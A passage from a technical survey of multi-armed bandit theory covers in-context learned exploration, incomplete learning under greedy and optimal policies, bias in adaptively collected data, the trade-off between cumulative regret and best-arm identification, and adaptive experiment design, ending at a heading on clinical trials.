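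*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) finds that networks learn to explore without an exploration bonus if the same problem recurs often enough and their memory is long enough. The theory predicts this, since information is valuable only if it can be used later. But the networks also kept exploring when training ignored payoffs from later episodes, which this reasoning doesn't explain. Their choices were random at first and became more consistent with experience, much as in Thompson sampling.

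*When Greedy Wins* (2025) trains language models on bandit problems and reports that they develop a bias toward exploitation. One of its training methods scores each choice by the chosen arm's true mean reward, so a choice gets no extra credit for a lucky result. In theory, this makes training less noisy without changing the policy it converges to.

High payoffs don't prove that a network has coherent beliefs. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, studied networks that learn to name the best arm from a record of choices and results. With unlimited training, such a network's probabilities would match the posterior, and choosing arms at random with those probabilities would be Thompson sampling. The researchers checked two properties that any such policy must have:

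- Rearranging the record must not change the choice probabilities, if the results themselves stay the same.
- The expected change in each probability after further observations must be zero, as it is for m.

The networks earned about as much as Thompson sampling but consistently failed the first test. Two variants that also predict payoffs, which the second test requires, failed both tests. The proof of Thompson sampling's regret bound needs the exact posterior probabilities, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to these networks.

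The choice of training problems is another limit. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal policy acts in an unfamiliar situation as if the uncertainty were known. If real problems differ from the training problems, the network has in effect learned the wrong prior.

### What changes when only the final choice counts

These methods, as described so far, play the leading arm most of the time because it gives the most reward, which wastes the laboratory's tests. Suppose two arms have normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by 0.5. Over 2,000 rounds, a good online policy uses the worse arm about 61 times, by the formula 2 log(T)/Δ². With the other 1,939 rounds spent on the better arm, the chance of naming the wrong arm is about 1 in 17,000. A laboratory that tested both arms equally would get the same accuracy from about 240 tests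 in total.

A UCB policy for the laboratory needs a much larger bonus that grows with the test budget instead of its logarithm, so that the policy doesn't give nearly all the tests to the leading arm. Thompson sampling needs a limit on the leading arm's share of the tests, which top-two sampling provides. Information-directed sampling can ignore regret and pick the test that reveals the most about which arm is best. Russo and Van Roy prove that the simple regret of this version is at most √(½KH/T) when payoffs lie within a range of 1.

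Tree search contains an offline problem, because simulated payoffs matter only as information for the real choice that follows. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that rules for pure exploration would in theory suit the search better than their UCB rule, although UCB has worked very well in practice.

A policy can be trained by rewarding its final answer. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) trains a network to choose tests and then name the best arm. In one task, there are up to 20 arms, each with a fixed payoff, and the network gets as many tests as there are arms. Testing every arm once is enough to find the best, while choosing 20 tests at random among 20 arms would miss about 36 percent of them on average. A policy trained on total payoff would have a reason to stop searching once it found an arm with a high payoff.

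The table compares the methods in their usual online form.

| Method | Horizon | Correlated beliefs | Computing cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bounds | Usually ignores the rounds left | Can use them in estimates, but won't play an arm just for what it reveals about others | Microseconds per choice in simple problems | Regret grows like log(T) with independent arms |
| Thompson sampling | Ignores the rounds left, so can explore too much near the end | Same as for upper confidence bounds | Microseconds per choice in simple problems | Regret, averaged over the prior, of at most √(½KHT) |
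| Information-directed sampling | Ignores the rounds left | Values what one arm reveals about others | About 0.01 to 0.2 seconds per choice with 10 to 70 arms | Same bound as Thompson sampling |
| Belief-state tree search | Plans for later rounds | Handles any beliefs it can sample from | Up to 1.5 seconds per choice in the maze | Approaches the optimal choice with enough simulations |
| Trained policy | Adapts to the horizon used in training | Can learn them from the training problems | 100 million training steps for two arms, then little per choice | Optimal only if training fully succeeds and the prior is right |

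## Will a decision-maker who learns only by acting find the best arm?

Even the optimal online policy can settle on an inferior arm forever. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. The shop learns about a price only by charging it. He showed that a shop that discounts future profits can follow the optimal policy and still never find out which price is more profitable. Two shops whose customers are equally likely to buy at each price can therefore charge different prices forever, just because their first few customers happened to behave differently.

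### When giving up is optimal

With γ = 0.9 and a uniform prior, the risky arm has a Gittins index of 0.7029. This exceeds the safe arm's payoff of 0.6, so the optimal policy starts with the risky arm. Suppose the risky arm's true success rate is 0.8 but the first trial fails, which happens one time in five.

The risky arm's m is now 1/3, so another trial would give up 0.267 of expected payoff. Even if that trial revealed the true success rate μ exactly, the expected gain in each later round would be only

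E[ max(μ − 0.6, 0) ] = 0.0213.

The later rounds have a total weight of 9, so the whole gain would be at most 0.192. The decision-maker should therefore switch to the safe arm for good. They then lose an average of 0.2 in every later round without knowing it.

Later failures can also end the trials, for example two failures after one success. In total, the optimal policy abandons this arm about 28 percent of the time, although it is clearly the better one.

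A more patient decision-maker makes this mistake less often. At γ = 0.99, three failures at the start are certainly enough to end the trials, because a fourth trial would give up 0.4 and even perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.203. An arm with a success rate of 0.8 starts with three failures less than 1 percent of the time. But for any γ below 1, some finite run of failures is long enough to end the trials, and any arm that can fail may produce that run.

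Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, proved a general theorem of this kind for independent arms with discounted payoffs. The discounting is essential because, if later payoffs count in full and there is no last round, a decision-maker can keep returning to every arm at increasingly long intervals without lowering the long-run average payoff, as in Robbins's rule for two coins.

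An offline learner with unlimited free tests has no reason to stop testing after a bad start. With the same uniform prior, the chance that the risky arm still looks worse than the safe one is about 3 percent after 20 tests and about four in a million after 100.

### How the greedy policy's mistake is different

The optimal policy gives up an arm only when the expected benefit of further trials is less than the expected reward lost by making them. The greedy policy ignores that benefit. In the example it never tries the risky arm, because 0.5 is less than 0.6.

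A decision-maker can also get stuck on a worse arm after trying every arm. Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, and the decision-maker plays each once, then always plays the arm with the higher average payoff. There is a one in ten chance that the better arm fails and the other succeeds. The better arm's average is then zero, and the other arm's average can fall but never reaches zero, so the decision-maker never returns to the better arm.

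This outcome alone adds an average of 0.03 per round to the regret, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, a decision-maker who is stuck loses about 300 successes, but could have lost at most ten by trying the abandoned arm ten more times.

### A price that reveals nothing

Greedy choice can also stop the learning when every option is open and the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule correctly. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, describe a seller who quotes a price to one customer after another, as a lender does with car loans. The price p can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The seller knows that customers are of one of two kinds:

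- If they are price-sensitive, the chance of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9p, and the best price is 0.78.
- If they are less sensitive, the chance of a sale is 0.8 − 0.3p, and the best price is 1.33.

At a price of 1, the chance of a sale is 0.5 in both cases, so neither a sale nor a refusal provides evidence about the customers. Harrison and colleagues call this an *uninformative price*.

Let q be the seller's probability that customers are less sensitive. A greedy seller maximises the expected revenue from the next customer by charging

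p = (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q),

which equals 1 when q = 2/3. A seller with this belief charges 1, learns nothing, and charges 1 again.

A seller who starts with a different belief can drift towards this one. As q approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and each customer's response changes q less. Harrison and colleagues prove that q never crosses 2/3, so if the seller starts at q = 1/2 and customers are in fact less sensitive, q cannot rise to 1 as it should.

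If customers are price-sensitive, q either falls to 0, which is correct, or gets stuck near 2/3. The expected change in a belief is zero, so the final values of q must average 1/2, its starting value. Overall, then, q ends at 2/3 with probability 3/4 and at 0 with probability 1/4. It can reach 0 only if customers are price-sensitive, and the seller gave that a probability of 1/2, so a seller with price-sensitive customers gets stuck half the time.

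In simulations that started at q = 1/2, the greedy seller's loss after 500 customers equalled the expected revenue from about 27 customers at the best price, and it was still growing steadily. Small changes to the policy made the loss much smaller. Keeping the price at least 0.2 away from 1 limited it to the revenue from about seven customers, even after 10,000 customers. Charging 0.5 whenever q was within 0.3 of 2/3 limited it to the revenue from about four customers after 2,000. Harrison and colleagues chose these settings by trying several in the same example, so a seller who knows less about demand should expect a larger loss.

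A greedy seller can avoid getting stuck at an uninformative price. In another of their examples, the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller learns the truth quickly without experimenting. But the economist Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that, with discounted profits, even a seller who follows the optimal policy may converge to an uninformative price.

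### When every payoff is informative

Greedy choice is much safer if every arm provides evidence about all the others. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, studied arms whose average payoffs all depend on a single unknown number Z:

μᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢZ.

The decision-maker knows every aᵢ and bᵢ. For example, a shop may know that if items were free, customers would take ten a day, but not know Z, the number of daily sales lost for each extra dollar in price. If it sells six items in a day at $2 each, it can estimate Z as (10 − 6)/2 = 2. It can then use that estimate to predict sales at every other price.

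If no bᵢ is zero, every payoff provides an estimate of Z, so the decision-maker eventually learns Z under any policy. With discounting, the greedy and optimal policies both settle on the best arm. Without discounting, the greedy policy's total regret stays finite for any fixed Z. Its average regret over a smooth prior can grow like log(T), because Z may be close to a value at which two arms are equally good. The bound on this average doesn't depend on the number of arms.

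One arm with bᵢ = 0 is enough to undo this. Its payoff doesn't depend on Z, so playing it reveals nothing about Z, just like playing the safe arm. Mersereau and colleagues prove that when payoffs are normally distributed and this arm is best for some values of Z, both the greedy and the optimal policies may play it forever even when another arm is better.

For problems with a finite set of possible payoff patterns, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the greedy policy to avoid regret that grows in proportion to T, whatever data it starts with. The condition is that knowing an inferior arm's exact average payoff would always be enough to show that the arm is inferior. The condition usually doesn't hold when arms are unrelated. For example, a doctor may know that one drug works for exactly half of patients, but it could still be the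 best drug available.

This theorem covers a greedy policy that acts on the single hypothesis that best fits the data. In the pricing example, a seller following this policy would charge either 0.78 or 1.33, and either price would help the seller learn which kind of customer they have. The seller in Harrison and colleagues' paper instead averages over the two hypotheses, so they can get stuck at a compromise price that is wrong under both.

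### When each case is different

Patients differ, and the best drug for one may not be the best for another. Because of this variation, a greedy doctor can learn about the drugs without deliberately exploring. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) models a doctor who sees several measurements for each patient before choosing a drug. A drug's expected payoff is a weighted sum of these measurements, and the doctor has to learn the weights.

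Suppose there is only one measurement, x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two drugs have expected payoffs of β₁x and β₂x. Whatever the doctor's estimates of β₁ and β₂, one drug looks better when x is positive and the other when x is negative. Each drug therefore goes to about half the patients, and the doctor keeps learning about both.

The general condition, *covariate diversity*, is that any split of the patients by whether a weighted sum of their measurements is above or below zero leaves enough variety on each side to estimate all the weights. Bastani and colleagues prove that with two arms, this condition and some standard assumptions, the greedy policy's regret grows like log(T), the slowest rate any policy can achieve in general. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that with enough diversity, the greedy policy's regret, averaged over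 the prior, grows almost as slowly as that of any other policy on the same problem.

Covariate diversity rules out drugs with a benefit that is the same for everyone, which are common in real problems. If the expected payoffs are c₁ + β₁x and c₂ + β₂x, a few bad results can lower the estimate of c₁ so much that the first drug looks worse for every patient. The greedy doctor then stops using it and never corrects the estimate. Having more than two drugs causes a similar problem, because a drug that doesn't look best for any patient isn't used. In these cases, the greedy policy succeeds only with some probability. Bastani and colleagues' lower bound suggests that this probability is higher with less noise, fewer arms and more initial data.

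*Greedy-First* begins with the greedy policy and checks whether each arm is still receiving sufficiently varied cases. If not, it switches to a policy that explores deliberately, so regret grows like log(T) even without covariate diversity. But if some arm is inferior for everyone, Greedy-First always switches eventually, even though that arm doesn't need more testing once it is clearly inferior.

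The greedy policy often does well in practice even without a guarantee. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 public datasets, where the greedy policy had lower regret than a wide range of other policies on more than 400.

### When there are very many arms

Losing the best arm matters less when there are many arms, because others are almost as good. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least √T arms, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that means at least 1,000 arms. The paper's greedy policy plays each arm once and then always plays the one with the highest average payoff.

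Suppose each payoff is a success or a failure and the arms' success rates have a uniform prior. About 5 percent of arms then have a success rate of at least 0.95. Bayati and colleagues prove that each of these arms has at least a 20 percent chance that its observed success rate stays above 0.9, however often the decision-maker plays it. Roughly 1 percent of all arms therefore have both a true success rate of at least 0.95 and an observed rate that stays above 0.9. With 1,000 arms, the chance of having no such arm is at most about 1 in 26,000.

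If some arm is good and lucky enough that its average stays above 0.9, the greedy policy plays another arm only while the other arm's average is also above 0.9. It therefore drops poor arms quickly, while policies that add a bonus for uncertainty keep retesting them. With ten arms, the same calculation guarantees only about a 10 percent chance that such a good and lucky arm exists.

With √T arms, the greedy policy's regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the slowest rate possible. With more arms than that, trying each one even once adds too much regret, so it's better to pick about √T at random and ignore the rest. This result requires enough arms with payoffs close to the best possible. For normally distributed payoffs, Bayati and colleagues could prove only that regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), although the greedy policy did better than its competitors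 in their simulations.

They also ran 8,000-round simulations in which each case had different measurements, taken from a real dataset. A greedy policy limited to a random subset of arms had the lowest regret of the policies tested when there were 300 arms, but the greedy policy did substantially worse when there were only eight. Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion for problems with many or infinitely many arms, and find that the greedy policy is especially competitive over short horizons.

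These results concern payoff. A decision-maker who leaves out most of the arms at random will probably never play the best one, but will usually settle on one that is nearly as good. A laboratory that needs the best compound itself can't rely on these results.

### The record that online learning leaves behind

Other people may later use the results to estimate how good each arm is. If earlier results influenced which arms the decision-maker played, the recorded average payoffs are usually too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three rounds. The decision-maker plays each of two success-or-failure arms once, then plays the one that did better, or the first arm if they tie.

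Suppose both arms succeed half the time. If the first arm succeeds in its first trial, it always gets another, and its final average is 1 or 0.5, or 0.75 in expectation. If it fails, it gets another trial only when the second arm also fails. Its average then stays at 0 half the time and otherwise has an expected value of 0.25, for an overall expectation of 0.125. Taking both possibilities together, the expected average is

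½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.125 = 0.4375,

although the true success rate is 0.5. More trials tend to correct a lucky start, but an unlucky start can end the trials and so remain in the record. The second arm's average has the same bias.

Nie and colleagues prove that the expected average is never too high for any arm if the policy meets two conditions:

- Other things being equal, a higher average never makes the policy less likely to choose an arm.
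- When the policy doesn't choose an arm, that arm's results don't affect which of the others it chooses.

The greedy policy, Thompson sampling and a common type of UCB policy all meet these conditions. Without them, the bias can be upward. For example, if a tester runs a second and final trial only when the first fails, and the success rate is 0.5, the expected average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625.

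The downward bias applies to an arm picked in advance, such as the first one. The highest average at the end still tends to be too high, with an expected value of about 0.69 in the three-round example. Posterior means avoid both biases if the prior is correct, because Bayes' rule accounts for how many results each arm has. For other uses, Nie and colleagues suggest either reserving some data for estimation or correcting statistically for how the policy chose the arms.

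The same process can distort people's impressions. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*. Suppose one restaurant always serves meals worth 6 out of 10, while another is equally likely to serve a 2 or a 10. Half of the second restaurant's new customers have a bad first meal, and those who never return go on believing it is terrible. Those who have a good first meal return and learn that its meals average 6. Over time, more people prefer the predictable restaurant, even if none of them minds risk. Denrell and March suggest that apparent aversion to risk or change may sometimes come from learning this way.

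Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who still try an option they think is worse, but less often. They collect less evidence about it, so a mistaken bad impression takes longer to correct than a mistaken good one.

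## Can one policy earn well and also identify the best arm?

Suppose a doctor treats 1,000 patients with a policy that aims to cure as many of them as possible, and must then recommend one drug for everyone else. The 1,000 results count as payoffs, as in the online setting, but the recommendation also matters. The policy has rarely used the inferior drugs, so the doctor has little evidence about them.

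Low cumulative regret gives some assurance that the recommended drug is good. If the doctor picks a drug at random, in proportion to how often the policy used each one, the expected simple regret equals the cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds. A policy that loses 20 cures over 1,000 patients therefore gives a recommendation that loses 0.02 cures per patient on average. But Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) proved in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that low cumulative regret also limits how good the recommendation can be.

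### Why good earnings limit the final choice

Suppose a policy's cumulative regret over n rounds stays below a constant times ε(n), whatever the arms' success rates are. The theorem covers any three or more success-or-failure arms with different success rates, all below 1. For at least one ordering of these arms,

simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and D is a positive constant that depends on the arms. This holds however the decision-maker uses the results to make the final choice. The theorem has to allow for reordering because a policy that always plays the first arm has no regret if that arm happens to be the best.

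For a good online policy, ε(n) is log(n), so simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n. With equal testing, simple regret falls exponentially. Doubling the number of rounds, n, squares the exponential factor for equal testing, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million, but only divides the online policy's lower bound by a fixed number.

The proof starts from a run of bad luck in which the best arm never succeeds. It compares this with a second problem in which the same arm always fails. The arm is inferior in the second problem, so a policy with low regret plays it only about log(n) times, up to a constant factor. In the original problem, that many plays might all fail by chance, and the policy then could not tell the two problems apart. If the best arm succeeds 60 percent of the time and the policy gives up on it after 14 straight failures, the chance that the first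 14 plays all fail is 0.4¹⁴, or about 1 in 370,000. If the decision-maker instead tested three arms equally over 1,000 rounds, the best arm would have to fail 333 times in a row to cause the same confusion.

The decision-maker could still recommend an arm that has never succeeded, so the proof includes the assumption that the worst arm has also produced only failures. The results then don't distinguish the best arm from the worst, and a decision-maker who favours one of them will be wrong if the two are swapped. Averaged over the possible orderings of the arms, the final choice is therefore wrong at least half the time.

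Bubeck and colleagues multiply the term inside the square root of a UCB policy's uncertainty bonus by a number α, so a larger α makes the policy explore more. If the decision-maker recommends the most-played arm, simple regret eventually falls at least as fast as 1/n² when α is 2 and 1/n⁴ when α is 3. But the bound on cumulative regret rises roughly in proportion to α.

### When there are few rounds

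Over short horizons, a UCB policy can still make a better final choice than equal testing. Bubeck and colleagues simulated two problems with 20 arms and 40 to 200 rounds, so equal testing gave each arm two to ten tests. In the first, 19 arms succeeded 50 percent of the time and one succeeded 66 percent. In the second, 18 arms succeeded 10 percent of the time, one 50 percent and one 90 percent.

Neither policy was clearly better with the fewest rounds, up to about 80 in the first problem. With more rounds, the UCB policy had lower simple regret in both problems because it soon concentrated its tests on the arms that were doing well. Equal testing must eventually achieve lower simple regret, but by then the regret is often too small for a computer to represent. Bubeck and colleagues therefore advise reading their lower bound as a statement about very long horizons.

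The conflict also depends on holding the success rates fixed while n grows. For any given n, the hardest problems with K arms have gaps of about √(K/n), which are too small to detect reliably in n rounds, so no policy can guarantee a simple regret below about √(K/n)/20. The best online policies guarantee a cumulative regret of order √(Kn). If the final arm is then chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to how often each arm was played, the simple regret is of order √(K/n). *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) points out that a policy can therefore be optimal for both aims in this worst-case sense, up to constant factors.

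### Identifying the best arm with a fixed budget

Best-arm identification has two main versions. With a *fixed budget*, the decision-maker has a set number of tests and tries to minimize the chance of choosing the wrong arm. With *fixed confidence*, the decision-maker sets an acceptable chance of error and tries to reach it in as few tests as possible.

For a fixed budget, Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that the difficulty depends mainly on

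H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²,

where the sum is over the inferior arms and Δᵢ is how far arm i's mean is below the best. The number of tests needed is of this order, apart from a factor of log(K). Close rivals contribute most of the total. If six arms have means of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, H is 36.6, of which the second-best arm accounts for 25.

Their *successive rejects* policy tests the remaining arms equally often, drops the one with the lowest average, and repeats until one arm is left. The schedule depends only on the number of arms and the budget. The laboratory with forty compounds and two hundred tests would test every compound twice and drop the 19 with the lowest averages. It would then test the other 21 once more, and continue until the last two had 22 tests each. Equal testing would give every compound five tests. With two arms, successive rejects is the same as equal testing.

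A UCB policy can do slightly better in theory if its exploration bonus grows with the budget, but the right size depends on H, which the laboratory doesn't know. Audibert and colleagues doubt that a policy can estimate H reliably enough while it runs. If its estimate is too high, it explores too little and may abandon the best arm after a few unlucky results. Successive rejects avoids this problem, but its guarantee can be weaker by a factor of about log(K) in the exponent. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proves a lower bound with a similar factor. This was surprising because no such factor had appeared in fixed-confidence problems.

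Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, studied how to combine the two aims over a fixed number of rounds, T. In their example, a company has 1,000 tests to find the best of ten possible vaccines and also wants to protect the people in the trial. Lowering the parameter γ in their UCB policy increases the bonus for uncertainty.

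Setting γ to log(T)/T keeps cumulative regret close to the lowest possible, but the guaranteed error probability falls only about as fast as 1/T. The error probability falls exponentially only if γ also shrinks exponentially, and the regret bound then grows in proportion to T. Zhong and colleagues prove that no policy can be optimal for both aims over a fixed horizon.

### Letting the results decide when to stop

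The conflict takes a different form when the decision-maker can choose when to stop. *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (Yang, Tan and Jin, 2024) studies a decision-maker who must name the best arm with an error probability of at most δ while keeping cumulative regret low before stopping. The minimum regret has the same constant as the Lai–Robbins bound, with log(1/δ) in place of log(T), and the paper's policy reaches it as δ approaches zero. But any policy that reaches this minimum needs a number of rounds that grows faster than log(1/δ), whereas a policy designed only to stop quickly does not.

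The reason is easiest to see with two arms. Suppose payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the means differ by Δ, and a share β of the plays goes to the better arm. For small δ, the experiment needs approximately

length = 2 log(1/δ) / (Δ² × β(1 − β)),

and its cumulative regret is

regret = 2 log(1/δ) / (Δ × β).

Playing the better arm more often lowers regret, as it does for a fully sequential policy. But the decision-maker must still observe the worse arm often enough to compare the two, and this takes longer when the worse arm gets a smaller share of the plays.

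For Δ = 0.1 and δ = 1/1,000,000, an equal split takes about 11,100 rounds and has a regret of 553. Giving the better arm 90 percent of the plays takes 30,700 rounds and lowers the regret to 307. At 99 percent, the experiment takes 279,000 rounds and has a regret of 279. The regret cannot fall below 276, however long the experiment lasts. Over a million rounds, explore-then-commit policies also have a regret of 553, and fully sequential policies have a regret of 276.

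### Putting a price on the length of an experiment

A long experiment can be a burden even when few people in it get an inferior option. A website may have to maintain several layouts, for example. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, modelled an experimenter who treats a population of n people one at a time. At any point, the experimenter can stop and give everyone left the same treatment. The cost to minimise is

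c × (length of the experiment) + (total regret over all n people),

where c is the cost of prolonging the experiment by one person. Total regret includes losses both during the experiment and after a wrong final choice. A more general version lets the cost of each person in the experiment depend on the treatment, as when one drug is more expensive than another.

In their policies, the experiment stops once the leading treatment is so far ahead of every other that the chance of a wrong choice is at most about 1/n, for the same reason as in the Lai–Robbins bound. Before stopping, the experimenter can choose treatments by *top-two Thompson sampling*, which Russo had proposed in 2016:

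1. Pick an arm by ordinary Thompson sampling. This is the leader.
2. Repeat the random draws until they pick a different arm. This is the challenger.
3. Play the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise.
4. Update the beliefs and check whether the experiment can stop.

If β is 1, top-two sampling is ordinary Thompson sampling. The difference matters most when one arm is almost certainly the best. If that arm has a 99.99 percent chance of being best, ordinary Thompson sampling tries another arm only once in 10,000 rounds, while top-two sampling with β = 0.5 does so in half of the rounds.

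The policy also divides the remaining plays well. An arm is more likely to be the challenger if it still has a good chance of being the best, so the policy plays close rivals more often than clearly inferior arms. In the long run, the evidence against every inferior arm grows at the same rate. Qin and Russo prove that an optimal policy must have this balance whatever the costs are. The costs affect only the leader's share of the plays.

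The experimenter can fix β or use a formula that adjusts it during the experiment. With two arms, the formula leads to √((c + Δ)/c) plays of the better arm for each play of the worse one. If c is 1/80 of Δ, for example, the better arm gets nine times as many plays. If c is much larger than Δ, the two arms are played almost equally often.

### How much shorter can an experiment be?

Qin and Russo compared top-two sampling with *epsilon-greedy*, which picks an arm at random in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average. They simulated the six arms with means from 0 to 1, a noise standard deviation of 1 and a population of 100 million, and averaged the results over 10,000 trials. Top-two sampling had much shorter experiments and much lower regret. Lowering β from nearly 1 greatly shortened the experiment and barely changed total regret.

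The table shows what their large-population formulas give for this problem. The shortest experiment has β = 0.446.

| Share of plays for the best arm | Length of the experiment | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4,200 | 620 |
| 70% | 5,500 | 490 |
| 90% | 14,200 | 440 |
| 99% | 135,000 | 420 |

Reducing the best arm's share from 99 to 90 percent makes the experiment about 90 percent shorter and adds only about 4 percent to total regret. The same formulas show why epsilon-greedy does badly. If it picks at random in 40 percent of rounds, each inferior arm gets about 7 percent of the plays, even the obviously poor ones. The experiment then takes about 15,200 rounds, with a regret of about 3,000.

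Qin and Russo also prove a general guarantee for large populations. For any β of at least 1/3, the policy's regret is at most 1/β times the minimum, and its length is at most 1/(1 − β) times the shortest possible. With a fair coin (β = 1/2), neither is more than twice its minimum. As regret approaches its minimum, the required length grows without limit relative to log(n), so the last small reduction in regret requires a large increase in length.

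These results depend on a population large enough that the benefit of finding the best treatment far outweighs the cost of the experiment. For a population of only 10,000, the formula for a 70 percent share gives an experiment of about 2,800 people, over a quarter of the population. If the two best arms differed by 0.02 instead of 0.2, the formula would require more than 200,000 people, so it would be better to choose one of the leading treatments quickly. Qin and Russo say their theory is unsuitable for small populations, expensive experiments or nearly undetectable differences.

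The theory also assumes that the experimenter can stop at any time. No equally precise theory exists for experiments that must end on a set date, even if the only aim is to name the best arm. It is unclear whether any single policy could be best for all sets of means in that case.

### Paying for each test

When tests are expensive compared with the penalty for a wrong choice, it may be best to do almost no testing. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (Harding and Kandasamy, 2025) describes a firm that pays to show possible advertisements to a focus group before choosing one. The firm can stop testing at any time. Its total cost is the price of the tests plus a penalty for choosing the wrong advertisement.

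Suppose there are two advertisements, a wrong choice costs 1, each test costs c, and the results have a standard deviation of σ. If the true difference between the advertisements is below σ√c, no policy can guarantee an expected cost below 1/4, which is half the expected cost of guessing at random. At c = 0.0001 and σ = 1, this applies to differences below 0.01. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take tens of thousands of tests, which would cost more than a wrong choice.

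If the penalty is instead the payoff lost by choosing the worse advertisement, small differences matter even less. Guessing is then nearly optimal when the difference is below roughly the cube root of σ²c, or about 0.05 in this example.

The firm doesn't know the difference between the advertisements in advance, so Harding and Kandasamy's policy limits how much it spends looking for a difference. It tests every remaining advertisement once per round and drops any that is clearly worse. It stops when one is left or when each remaining one reaches a maximum number of tests, which depends on c. In the two-advertisement example with a fixed penalty, that maximum is about 1,800 tests each. When the penalty is fixed, the policy's cost is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound. When the penalty is the lost payoff, the same is true of its worst-case cost.

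### Estimating every arm

Researchers often want to know how well each option works, including the inferior ones, and this goal conflicts more directly with earning than identifying the best arm does. After m plays of an inferior arm, the standard error of its average is proportional to 1/√m, while the regret from those plays is proportional to m. To estimate the difference between two arms with an error of order 1/√T after T rounds, the decision-maker must give each arm a fixed share of the rounds, so regret grows in proportion to T. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves that this trade-off still holds when one person's treatment can affect other people.

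Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues (2017), in *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits*, used educational games as an example. The designers want to learn how well each teaching method works, but players who have a bad experience may leave. The policy has a fixed number of rounds, n, and tries to maximise

w × (average payoff) − (1 − w) × (average estimation error).

Error here means the typical error of an arm's average, multiplied by √n so that the balance between the two aims stays the same for short and long experiments. The weight w is between 0 and 1. Suppose two arms have mean payoffs of 1 and 2 and equally noisy results. At w = 0, each should get half of the plays. The better arm should get about 69 percent at w = 0.5 and 91 percent at w = 0.9.

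The best shares also depend on how noisy each arm is, which the policy must estimate. Ordinary UCB fails here because it uses optimistic estimates of both noise and payoffs. It may underestimate the noise of an arm with few results, and then test that arm too rarely to correct the mistake. Erraqabi and colleagues' policy first tests any arm with fewer than about √t results after t rounds. Otherwise, it calculates the best shares from its current estimates and plays the arm furthest below its target share.

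Some experiments test combinations of actions, so the results may not reveal each action's separate effect. For such experiments, *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) looks for policies that no alternative can improve on in regret or estimation error without doing worse on the other. It ignores constant and logarithmic factors, and its error measure covers only the actions that the experiment can estimate reliably.

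### When payoffs change after the experiment

The best option during an experiment may not be the best afterwards. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. In between, a website could test new designs on a small group of users and measure both sales and privacy. A design with weak privacy might earn the most before enforcement but become expensive once penalties applied.

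Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, studied this problem when the decision-maker doesn't choose the experiment's end date. The decision-maker experiments for N rounds, then uses one arm for the remaining T − N. The decision-maker knows how each result would translate into a payoff after the rewards change, but not the arms' average results. The table gives the lowest worst-case regret for ten arms and a million rounds in total, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

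| Rounds of experimentation (N) | Regret grows like | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | T × √(K/N) | 100,000 |
| 500,000 | K^(1/3) × (T − N)^(2/3) | 13,600 |
| 990,000 | √(KT) | 3,200 |

When the experiment is short, the decision-maker should use all of it to find the best arm for later. If instead the period after the change is short, the problem is close to an ordinary online one. Between these extremes, the arm that earns well during the experiment may be worse later, so rounds spent on it provide little evidence for the final choice.

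Jiang and colleagues' policy reserves a fixed part of the experiment for learning which arm will be best after the change, and uses the rest to earn as much as possible under current conditions. They prove that adjusting the size of the reserved part as results come in can't improve the worst-case growth rate of regret.

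## What do clinical trials and field experiments show?

Clinical trials have motivated research on bandits since Thompson's 1933 paper, but doctors have rarely used bandit policies to run them. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, a 2015 paper by Sofía Villar, Jack Bowden and James Wason, reported that the theory had not yet been used in an actual trial. It used simulations to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

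### Simulated trials

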